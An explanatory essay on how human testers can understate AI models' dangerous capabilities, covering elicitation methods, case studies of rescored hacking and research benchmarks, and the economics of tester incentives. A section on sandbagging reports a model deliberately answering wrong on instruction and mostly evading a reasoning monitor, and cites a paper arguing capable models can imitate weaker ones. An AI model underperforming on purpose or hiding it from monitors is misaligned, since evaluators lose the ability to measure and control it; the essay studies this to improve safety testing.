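# Do Human Testers Underperform When They Test AI Systems for Dangerous Capabilities?

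## What does it mean for a safety tester to underperform?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. In a dangerous-capability test, someone tries under controlled conditions to get a model to do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer or troubleshooting an experiment on a virus, or a harmless stand-in for it. Governments and outside organisations run these tests too. Companies began making the practice a policy in 2023, when Anthropic and then OpenAI published plans that set out how they would respond to what their models could do. Google followed in 2024.

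A tester underperforms when the model could have done the task but the test ends without showing it, so the model looks safer than it is. The term doesn't imply blame, because it covers testers who had only two days and too little computing power as well as those who didn't bother.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm. They design proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler tasks that call on the same abilities. They try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as delaying its release until the risk has been dealt with. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this procedure assumes that a model probably lacks the ability, and is safe to deploy, if the evaluators can't get it to do the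 tasks. That conclusion is reliable only if the evaluators made a good attempt.

### From a test score to a release decision

Developers use capability thresholds to turn test scores into decisions. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at "Critical" could open new ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", which a model should cross before it reaches the dangerous level itself. Anthropic's commitments are less binding than they used to be. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), thresholds inform a published risk report, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision, and the strictest measures are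 recommendations for the whole industry that the company won't promise to follow alone.

OpenAI's Astra model shows how a capability threshold can affect a release. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability and was slowing development while it tested further. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold because it could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later, after weeks of delay, and at first limited its advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

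That was a positive finding. In biology, the same model produced a null result, meaning that testing didn't find the dangerous capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra fell short of the Critical threshold on all four tests of biological design. On one of them, predicting how mutations change a human protein, its best score was 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60 that OpenAI had set partly by surveying 14 outside experts. OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical in biology. Google applies the same reasoning as a general rule in its own framework. If a model reaches none of the framework's thresholds, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment.

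### One hacking task, five ways of testing it

Underperformance here concerns how hard a tester tries at capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. In an invented but typical hacking task, a tester sets up a server running a program with a memory bug and hides a secret string in a file that only an intruder could read. The model passes if it returns the string.

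The easiest test is a plain prompt. The tester pastes in the program's source code and asks for an attack. The model may refuse, since developers train models to turn down such requests. If it answers, it has to write the whole attack without testing any of it, and one wrong memory address is enough to make the attack fail.

So the tester adds tools, perhaps a command line and a debugger. The model can then run its attack and see where the program crashes.

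For a long job, the tester also builds a scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold feeds each result back to the model, keeps notes when the work exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once, and can prompt the model to check its answer before submitting. It can also set several copies of the model to work on parts of the problem. When OpenAI tested Astra on a real web browser, its experts gave the model web access and up to 64 copies. The first working attack came after 29 hours, so the experts would have recorded none if they had stopped after a day. That attack was against a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

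A tester can also underperform by making too few attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 5%, a single attempt fails 95% of the time, but the chance of at least one success is 64% in twenty attempts and 92% in fifty. An attacker who can make fifty attempts needs only one to work. Some benchmarks account for this by allowing several attempts. ExploitBench, one of the hacking tests in Astra's assessment, gives full credit for a vulnerability if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code on the target.

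Further training comes last because it costs the most and needs access to the model itself. A developer can train a version that doesn't refuse requests, called a "helpful-only" model, and then train it on many similar break-ins. An outside tester can do neither unless the developer provides the means.

Testers can't keep trying to fix failures forever, so they need a rule for deciding which ones to count as real. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, advised testers to sort failures by how easily they could be fixed. Under its rules, a failure is spurious if a bug cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or the model submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. The tester should fix the problem or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a hard technical point, the tester should make an honest effort to fix that on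 practice tasks, then count any remaining failures as real. A middle group covers habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others. METR called these rules informed guesswork and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

How refusals are scored can alone determine whether a model crosses a threshold. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63% when OpenAI counted its refusals as failures and 90% when it counted them as successes.

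### Why the score is a lower bound

A model that gets the secret string has shown that it can, but if it doesn't, the tester has learned only that it failed under one prompt, one scaffold and one budget. If *S*(*e*) is the score a model reaches under elicitation method *e*, a test reports the highest *S*(*e*) among the methods the tester tried. The score that matters for safety is the highest *S*(*e*) among all the methods that skilled, motivated users could try, which is at least as high if those methods include the tester's. The difference between the two scores is the elicitation gap, and testing that leaves a gap large enough to mislead is called under-elicitation.

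Developers accept that their tests can understate what a model can do. OpenAI's card for Astra states that "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities" and that better prompting, more training, longer runs and different scaffolds could raise the result. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report model abilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites METR's finding that, on some tasks where a model acts on its own, the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version.

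A passing score doesn't establish even a lower bound on a model's ability unless the model used that ability to pass. OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is too high, because the model had probably seen some of the benchmark's old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one, and used that to break in.

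Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testing can't supply an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation has reached its best. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, defines elicitation in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* as a procedure that yields an upper bound. But that bound covers only what a particular group of people could extract from the model, so the two positions are closer than they look. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team outnumbers all the likely attackers together and is probably more skilled, so if it can't get the model to do the dangerous thing, the terrorists probably can't either.

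That argument is sound only if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the team can test it again as methods improve. It is much weaker against a state with a large budget, and it fails if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can then work on them. Barnett and Thiergart grant that testers could in principle outdo attackers, but they thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 missed important abilities or routes to harm. A year later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still judged tests in general insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

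A developer could at least show that its elicitation matches the effort its likely attackers would make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider half marks on this point because the provider named its methods (prompting, further training, tools) without linking them to what an attacker would do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends a weaker standard, in which developers publish each result as a lower bound together with the test conditions. That seems the minimum, and it would let a reader see whether a model failed after fifty attempts with a good scaffold or after one attempt in a chat window.

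### Four causes of a weak test

Suppose four people test the same model on the hacking task, and all four report that it didn't find the string.

One tester holds back on purpose. Her manager has told her that a positive result would delay the launch, so she leaves out a scaffold that she expects to work. Another makes little effort. He gets a flat fee, runs the default prompt once and never opens the transcript, which would have shown him that a bug had cut the instructions off halfway. A third works hard but has only four days, a small computing budget, and access to just the public version of the model, which keeps refusing requests. The last has time, money and good intentions but lacks the skill. She has never built a scaffold for this sort of work, so she mistakes the limits of her own ability for the limits of the model.

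The score sheet records what the model did, so it looks the same in every case. The tester may have stopped because of a conversation with a manager, a contract, a budget or a career concern, and the results may not show which. These causes need very different remedies, though. Better pay might persuade a tester on a flat fee to try harder, but it would not help one who doesn't know how to build a scaffold.

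The line between deliberate underperformance and outside constraints isn't always clear. A manager who allows only four days for testing because he would prefer a null result is holding back deliberately, even if the tester under him does her best. Constraints can also matter when nobody intends to weaken the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined whether Astra could evade the systems that monitor its reasoning. It disclosed that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis and that it could not complete the part in which the model acts on its own over many steps.

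Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Either people or a model can do it, and the two need separate evidence. People sandbag when a developer or tester chooses a weak method, or trains a model to fail a particular test, in order to get a low score. A model sandbags when it gives worse answers than it could because it is being tested. OpenAI tested whether Astra could sandbag by telling it to. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and when the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. This shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed, but not whether it would do so unprompted. Extra effort by the tester helps with the other causes of underperformance, but may not help when a model sandbags. *What Lies Beyond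 Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a model able to make every distinction its evaluator makes can imitate a weaker model exactly, however hard the evaluator tries to draw out its full ability. Redwood Research is more hopeful that further training can remove the behaviour, provided the model also sandbags during that training and the training penalises it.

### Who does the testing

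Most of the work starts with the developer's own staff, who have the deepest access. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models. For Astra, these included SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and Irregular, a security company. Government institutes such as the UK's also get early access to some models. Developers also hire experts on contract. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, scientists with doctorates wrote up laboratory procedures they had used themselves, and 12 others took the test to set the human standard. If experts in that last role are careless, the standard is too low and the model looks more dangerous than it is, which is the opposite of the usual effect of low effort.

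Crowdworkers, whom companies hire online for short tasks and usually pay by the task or the hour, can write attack prompts in bulk. Prize hunters work for bounties. Elicitation bounties pay them to get the most out of a model on a set task, while Anthropic's bug bounties pay them to find ways around its safeguards. Participants in uplift trials are also testers, though they may not think of themselves that way. These trials compare people working with and without a model on a task related to harm, so if participants use the model poorly, the trial will understate how much it helps.

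Some of these people test what a model can do, and others test whether its safeguards hold. Capability testers try to remove a model's refusals because they get in the way of the test, while red-teamers, who attack a system to find its failures before others do, try to get past the refusals to test the safeguards. SecureBio did both kinds of testing on Astra. It measured the model's biological ability with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, then tested a protected version, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Four private red-teaming firms also looked for jailbreaks, prompts that defeat the safeguards, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

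A weak tester makes a model seem safer than it is, by underestimating its abilities in a capability test or overestimating its safeguards in a safeguard test. The capability test usually comes first, and an error there can affect whether the safeguards are assessed. Under Google's framework, a model gets a formal assessment of whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough once it has reached a threshold, so a model wrongly judged to be below every threshold would skip that assessment.

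## How much capability do testers miss?

The most direct evidence comes from cases in which two teams ran the same tests and the second team got much higher scores from the same model or a similar one. The best-documented cases date from 2024 and involve models that are now obsolete, so the scores don't measure what current AI can do. They do show how far a published score can fall below what a model could already do. The second team sometimes gave the model better tools. In other cases it allowed more attempts or added up the same results differently. Headline comparisons tend not to separate these differences.

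### Meta's memory attacks

In April 2024 Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests that included exploiting memory bugs. The researchers wrote software that generated small programs, each with a flaw, then asked models for an input that would exploit it. In a buffer overflow, a program copies the user's text into a fixed-size block of memory without checking its length, so text that is too long overwrites a neighbouring value. A model got half marks for changing that value and full marks for changing it to a number in the right range. A second test covered a wider variety of memory bugs and scored each attempt 1 or 0.

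Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow tests, and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 5%. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, reran both tests. They thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically hard. In Meta's setup, a model received the program's source code and had to reply with one string in a fixed format. It couldn't write out any reasoning or run the program. Their scaffold, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, and checked automatically whether each attack had worked. With up to 16 steps per attempt and up to 20 attempts, the top score rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows and from 24% to 76% on the wider memory test.

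Their detailed results for GPT-4 Turbo make it possible to separate the causes. On the wider memory test, they also added AddressSanitizer, a tool that makes a program crash as soon as it misuses memory. This makes a successful attack easier to trigger and detect.

| GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Wider memory test | Wider memory test, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 2% | 16% | 12% |
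| The same, with the crash detector | not used | 32% | 26% |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts (with the detector on the memory tests) | 20% | 42% | 32% |
| Naptime, one attempt | 71% | 36% | 32% |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 100% | 76% | 55% |

The buffer overflow comparison is fair. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 20% with Meta's prompt even when given twenty attempts, and all of that came from answers that earned half marks. With Naptime, it scored 71% in a single attempt. Most of the difference came from giving the model room to reason and letting it run the program.

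The other comparison, a rise from 24% to 76%, is weaker than the headline suggests. The 24% was an earlier top score by a different model, and GPT-4 Turbo had started from 16%. The crash detector alone doubled that. Adding the Naptime scaffold made almost no difference on a single attempt, and the score rose sharply only when the model had both the scaffold and 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand also noticed that many of the programs crashed on any unexpected character, which gave models an easy way to pass. After they removed this shortcut, the score fell to 55%. When both sides had the detector and 20 attempts, the scaffold still raised the score from 32% to 55%.

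Weaker models gained less from the scaffold. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 19% on buffer overflows after 20 attempts with Meta's prompt and 21% after 20 with Naptime. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 26% with Naptime, then 72% once Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. Nothing in Meta's prompt had indicated that the task involved a vulnerability.

Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress before they could help professional security researchers in their daily work, and they didn't think they had found a dangerous one. So Meta may well have been right about the danger in spring 2024, but its test couldn't support that conclusion, because a much more capable model could have scored just as badly under the same rules.

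### InterCode-CTF

In a capture-the-flag challenge, like the invented hacking task described earlier, a player breaks into a system to find a hidden string. For *InterCode* (2023), Yang and colleagues took 100 of these challenges from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40%. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (December 2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of AI, reported solving 95%.

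Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, later described this as a rise from 40% to 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks of work. (They used 92% because the 95% run had also used a stronger model, o1-preview, to make plans.) This description is slightly wrong, because the 40% came from the older GPT-4. Turtayev and colleagues had also dropped 15 of the 100 tasks, mostly because those tasks depended on web pages that were no longer available.

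Correcting for this makes the gap larger. Turtayev and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on the same 85 tasks with a scaffold based on the original one, and it solved 30% in one attempt and 50% in ten. With their improved scaffold, it solved 92% in five attempts, so the scaffold accounts for more of the rise than the extra attempts do. The original-style scaffold would also have led a tester to conclude that GPT-4o was worse at hacking than the older GPT-4, since GPT-4 solved 47% in a single attempt and GPT-4o solved 30%.

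The improvements were all ordinary. The baseline scaffold allowed ten commands per task, showed the model only its last five commands and results, and cut each result off at 500 characters. Turtayev and colleagues gave the model its whole history, longer results and 30 turns. They installed standard hacking tools, including ones they had seen the model try to use when they weren't installed. They also had the model draw up a plan partway through the task. Before each command, the model wrote out a thought, following a method called ReAct that other researchers had already published.

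To see which change mattered, they started from the 95% version, which solved 81 tasks, and undid one change at a time. Going back to the old way of reading the model's commands reduced the number of tasks solved by eight. Cutting the turns from 30 to ten reduced it by four, and removing either the extra tools or the planning step reduced it by three. So the gap came from many small faults, and it is harder to spot because a tester who fixed any one of them would have seen only a modest gain.

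Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although most of those tasks looked easy enough to solve in a turn or two. Another time, the agent used a web address from a different challenge and returned that challenge's flag. Memorised answers would also have helped GPT-4o under the weak scaffold, so they probably don't explain most of the difference, but they do make 92% a doubtful measure of hacking skill.

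### Two disputed scores on RE-Bench

RE-Bench is METR's set of seven machine-learning research problems, each of which takes a human expert several hours. In one, the model has to speed up a training script without changing the result. A score of 0 matches the working solution the model starts with, and a score of 1 matches a good expert solution. Companies have used the benchmark to judge whether a model could accelerate AI research.

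Anthropic ran modified versions of four of these problems for its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the model averaged 0.24. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that the previous model, usually known as Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR tested it on the same four problems. Taken at face value, the difference between testers (0.30) was ten times the difference between models (0.03).

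The scores probably can't be taken at face value. Anthropic had warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in internal infrastructure, though it didn't mention METR's figure or say how large the effect might be. Stein-Perlman assumed that the real reason for the difference was worse elicitation. He had been more cautious in an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, where he wrote that METR's way of reporting its scores seemed complicated and that he hadn't investigated it. He also noted that Anthropic had run one of the problems only four times, though results varied a lot between runs.

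Another of Stein-Perlman's examples points to a different explanation. He says Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench. Google gave the score as 0.73 in the May update of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), noting that it had recalculated the figure "using METR's methodology". It mentioned no new scaffold or new runs. Stein-Perlman attributes the increase to the number of attempts that the score takes into account.

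Changing the scoring rule can easily have an effect that large. Suppose a model scores 1 on one run in eight and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.125. If the rule keeps the best of eight runs, the same model's expected score is 1 − (7/8)^8, or about 0.66.

If METR's 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 also counted several attempts, the scoring rule could explain the whole difference from Anthropic's 0.21, and Anthropic's elicitation may have been no worse than METR's. Anthropic's report doesn't give enough detail to settle this. The safest reading is that the two RE-Bench cases are one case about scoring, and neither shows what better tools or more skilled testers would have added.

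Which scoring rule is appropriate depends on how easily a user can check the model's answers. RE-Bench problems have a measurable result, such as how fast a script runs, so a user can run the model eight times and keep the best answer, which makes the higher score the relevant one. The average is more informative when checking an answer takes an expert as long as writing one. Google printed the new figure but didn't change its argument. It still put the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance on average, and cited its "poor median performance" as a reason to think it couldn't greatly speed up AI research. That may have been correct, but Google didn't explain why the typical attempt mattered more than the best one.

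Anthropic's decision relied less on those four RE-Bench problems, for which it set no pass mark, than on 42 hard software-engineering problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23% of the 42 on average, below the threshold of 50%.

### How far the criticism of company reports goes

Stein-Perlman used these cases in a wider critique of the test reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by June 2025. He mainly objected to how the companies interpreted their results. For instance, OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI didn't explain why it still judged the model to be below its threshold.

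He also argued that the companies were underestimating their models. He wrote that they sometimes left out important tools, or recorded a failure when the model gave up early or put its answer in the wrong format, all of which a real user could fix. He also objected that OpenAI and Anthropic allowed only one attempt on AI research tasks. Anthropic had once planned to allow ten, because it reasoned that a model that succeeds one time in ten can probably be improved to succeed much more often. Anthropic did still count multiple attempts on hacking challenges, between 5 and 30 in its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

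Stein-Perlman called his examples cherry-picked and said that public information didn't allow a systematic analysis. He still concluded that the capabilities companies report are substantially, and sometimes massively, weaker than the true ones. That's plausible, but his examples give it only limited support. The clearest is Meta's, which Project Zero had exposed a year earlier. Scoring may explain the other two.

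Some of the dispute soon became less urgent. A few months later, Stein-Perlman reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Once a company accepts that, its case for safety depends on its safeguards rather than on a low score. Under-elicitation is still a problem wherever a company relies on a null result, as OpenAI did for Astra and the Critical threshold in biology.

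### Elicitation measured in training compute

Gains of 40 points on one test and 10 on another aren't directly comparable. One way to compare them is to estimate how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If *f*(*C*) is the score of a model trained with compute *C* and tested plainly, and better elicitation raises that model's score to *f*(*mC*), then the elicitation had the same effect as multiplying the training compute by *m*.

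The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites a 2023 estimate of gains "comparable to increasing training compute between five and twenty times". If a test score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, a scaffold that adds 7 points is worth about five times the compute (10^0.7), and one that adds 13 points is worth about twenty times. On that estimate, a tester who uses only a bare prompt may see only the capability that a careful tester would find in a model trained with a fifth to a twentieth of the compute.

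Google sets its alert thresholds well below the dangerous level so that models developed before the next round of tests won't reach that level unnoticed. An elicitation gap reduces this safety margin because the current model is already closer to the dangerous level than testers measured.

The range is only a rough guide, though. It treats the benefit of elicitation as a multiplier that carries over from one model to another, and the Naptime results suggest that it often doesn't. On buffer overflows, the same scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 20% to 100% but did almost nothing for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which struggled to use it. Developers also now train models to reason at length and use tools, which builds in some of the gains that elicitation could provide in 2023. Applying the old multiplier to these models would count part of the gain twice.

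### Is the gap shrinking?

There are reasons to expect that it is. Meta's mistake would be harder to make today, when models write out their reasoning by default and ready-made coding agents come with a command line. In a prize contest that Palisade ran in March 2025, an off-the-shelf agent solved 19 of 20 challenges, as many as a custom scaffold that took about 500 hours to build. But in a harder contest the same month, the custom scaffold solved 20 of 62 challenges. Palisade's version of the off-the-shelf agent solved five, because Palisade hadn't set it up to deal with outside machines.

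Older benchmarks can also give a false impression of progress. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which scores METR's run logs as passes or failures, Claude Opus 4.5 has a success rate of 62% and its successor, Opus 4.6, has a rate of 97%. Even perfect elicitation could add only three percentage points to Opus 4.6's score. The gap has become this small mainly because the test is now too easy, so it is little evidence of what testers miss on harder problems.

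Testers can miss more capability on harder problems. Astra needed more than a day to break into a real browser, so a team that stopped after a day would have missed that ability. Scoring also matters, since whether Astra crossed the threshold on OpenAI's laboratory test depended entirely on how refusals were scored.

Establishing a trend in how much capability testers miss would require testing each generation of models with both weak and strong elicitation, on tasks hard enough that neither score came near the maximum. The cases above can't show a trend because they used different models, tasks and scoring rules. I would guess that crude errors have become rarer, while long tasks have created new ways to underestimate a model that are more expensive to avoid.

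### What a gap can't show

Petrov and Volkov give three reasons why a second team may get more from a model than the first did: people have since learned how to use the model, the second team puts in more effort, or the second team gets lucky. Only the difference in effort reflects badly on the first team, and readers can't tell from the two scores which reason applies.

Meta could have allowed for both ReAct and the general finding that models do better when they can reason before answering, since both were public when it ran its tests. The first testers of InterCode-CTF did not have GPT-4o or its feature for producing reliably formatted output. Removing that feature reduced the number of tasks Palisade solved more than any other change to the scaffold. Those first testers were also building a benchmark for programming agents, not trying to find out whether a model was dangerous. Glazunov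 and Brand had specialist skills and had been working on Naptime since the middle of 2023, so a gap between their results and those of a team running a broad set of automated tests does not prove that the other team was lazy.

Sometimes a model scores higher on a later test partly because it has changed. Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro's hacking performance had risen significantly since its first report, and attributed this to both a better scaffold and further training. The first test missed only the part of that rise that came from the scaffold.

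Repeated tuning on the same tasks can make a score partly a matter of luck. Turtayev and colleagues tried several designs on the same 85 tasks, read the logs, fixed what had gone wrong and reported the best result. Some of those fixes may not help on new tasks, so 92% is a poor forecast of how the same scaffold would do elsewhere. The result is still relevant because an attacker would also tune a method to the target.

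Selection bias is a bigger problem when estimating the typical gap. A team that reruns a test and sees the score jump from 5% to 100% is more likely to publish than one that gets 5% again, and such jumps become standard examples. The known cases therefore probably overstate the average gap, and nobody can tell from them how often a dangerous-capability test goes badly wrong.

The second team's score is also a lower bound, which creates an error in the other direction. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 60% of Meta's wider memory test with Naptime's usual limit of 16 steps, and 76% when Glazunov and Brand allowed 32 steps. They hadn't searched extensively for better settings.

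## Why might a tester gain from finding less?

Unless a second team reruns a test, readers have only the first tester's report to go on. They can learn from it whether the model did the task, but often not how hard the testers tried to get it to do so. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how much context they gave. Thirteen had no information about the testers' access and resources, which include time, funding and computing power. Seventeen left out how the testers got the job and what they earned from it.

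Whoever commissions a test (the principal) can't see how hard the tester (the agent) works. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), sets out a simple version. The agent chooses an effort *e*, and the principal sees only an outcome *x* = *e* + ε, where ε is luck. The principal can make pay depend on *x* but not on *e*. The agent has to work every extra hour, but the principal gets most of the benefit, so the agent tends to stop sooner than the principal would like. Moral hazard is this tendency to work less when the person paying can't observe the effort.

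Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an extra signal is worth using in a contract only if it adds information about what the agent, here the tester, did. A null result adds little, because a thorough search of a harmless model and a careless search of any model can both produce one. A log of every attempt would add more.

Paying testers for what they find makes their income depend on whether the model is dangerous, which they don't control. In the simplest form of Holmström's model, the best share of the measured outcome to give the agent is α = 1/(1 + *r*σ²*c*″). Here *r* is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of luck in the outcome, and *c*″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. The more luck there is, the closer the best share gets to zero. A flat fee can therefore be sensible even when the buyer badly wants a good test.

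The theory assumes that the principal wants the tester to make an effort, which is probably true of a government institute but not of every buyer. A developer would rather learn about a danger from its own tester than from an attacker, but a positive finding can delay a launch, as OpenAI's finding did with Astra. The public relies on the developer and the developer relies on the tester, so low effort can start with either the developer or the tester.

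### Work that nobody can measure

Some of a tester's work is easy to measure, such as how many benchmarks he ran and whether he met the deadline. Reading transcripts and rebuilding a scaffold are much harder to judge from outside. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs like this. It begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

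Their formal example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and the job is worthless to her without care. The builder is happy to work a certain number of hours without a bonus, and on a fixed fee he'll divide those hours as she asks. If she adds any bonus for speed, he earns more by spending every hour on speed, so he stops taking care. The best contract in this model is a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

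The result is so extreme because the builder has no reason of his own to prefer careful work and finds an hour of either task equally tiring. Real people would probably cut back on care without abandoning it. But a bonus for completing more tests, or for finishing before a launch date, would likewise take testers' time away from investigating failures, which proved useful in Palisade Research's retest of InterCode-CTF.

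A bounty for each finding could also steer testers towards dangers that are quick to demonstrate. Few testers would wait 29 hours for an attack on a browser to succeed if they could collect several smaller bounties in that time. People can also cheat to meet measured targets. Holmström cites Wells Fargo, where branch managers under pressure to sell more products opened accounts without their customers' knowledge.

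Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. In AI testing, one employee could run the standard benchmarks, with pay tied to output, while a colleague on a fixed salary investigated why the model had failed. This protects time for careful work, but the employer would still need another way to judge whether the colleague used that time well.

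### Who hires the tester next

People also work hard to impress future employers. Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) showed that these career concerns can help or harm the current employer, depending on how well the employee's and employer's interests align. Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018) corrected some of the mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

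A tester's incentives depend heavily on who will be hiring. If government institutes recruit people with a record of finding dangers, an ambitious tester will search hard. If most of the work comes from developers who like punctual reports with no surprises, an ambitious tester has reason to find less. A missed capability is also less likely to be noticed than a false alarm, which the developer's staff will quickly dispute. It may stay hidden until someone else finds it, and by then the tester may have moved on.

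Outside testers have another reason to worry about reporting unwelcome findings. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. It is unclear how much this changes what testers report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research into when, why and how evaluators can be swayed.

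### A worked example

A small model shows how these pressures could affect a search. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

There is a probability π that an AI model has a dangerous capability. The tester commits in advance to *h* hours of searching. If the capability is there, she finds it with probability

*d* = 1 − e^(−λ*h*),

where λ measures how productive her searching is. At λ = 0.02, the first hour has about a 2% chance of success, and each later hour adds a little less to the total. An hour costs her *c*. A finding is worth *V* to her, which is her reward minus the cost of delivering unwelcome news. A flat fee doesn't enter the calculation because she gets it whatever she finds.

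Her expected gain from searching is π*V*(1 − e^(−λ*h*)) − *ch*. One more hour is worth πλ*V*e^(−λ*h*) to her and costs *c*, so she does best to stop when the two are equal:

*h* = (1/λ) ln(πλ*V*/*c*).

If πλ*V* is no greater than *c*, even the first hour costs more than it is worth and she doesn't search at all.

Suppose π = 0.3, λ = 0.02, *c* = $50 and a finding earns her $120,000. If the unwelcome news costs her $20,000 in lost future work, *V* is $100,000 and she searches for about 124 hours. If she loses $100,000 instead, *V* is $20,000 and she stops after about 44 hours. When *V* is below about $8,300, she doesn't search at all.

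Bayes' rule gives the chance that the capability is present after a null result:

P(present | null) = π(1 − *d*) / [π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)].

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 300 have the capability and 700 don't. The 124-hour search misses 25 of the 300, so 25 of its 725 null results are wrong. The 44-hour search misses 125, so 125 of its 825 null results are wrong.

| Net value of a finding to the tester | Hours of search | Chance of finding the capability if present | Chance it is present after a null result |
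|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 124 | 92% | 3% |
| $20,000 | 44 | 58% | 15% |
| Below about $8,300 | 0 | 0% | 30% |

A null result leaves more than four times as much risk after the shorter search as after the longer one, but the buyer can't easily tell which search she paid for. The longer search ends in a null result 72.5% of the time and the shorter one 82.5% of the time, so a single null result is only slightly more likely to have come from the shorter search. She would need many reports from the same tester, or some other evidence of effort, to tell which search the tester ran.

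All of this can happen even if the tester doesn't want the model to look safe. She gains nothing from a null result itself and would be $20,000 better off with a finding, but she stops when another hour is no longer worth it to her. The public would want her to continue for much longer. If finding the capability would prevent $10 million of harm, replacing *V* with that figure gives a search of about 355 hours.

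Low skill makes the effect of weak incentives worse. Suppose λ is halved to 0.01, so that each hour of searching achieves about half as much. A tester with *V* = $100,000 partly compensates by working longer, for about 179 hours. With *V* = $20,000, she gives up after only 18 hours, with a 17% chance of finding the capability. An observer might attribute that result entirely to lack of skill, although better pay would also have helped.

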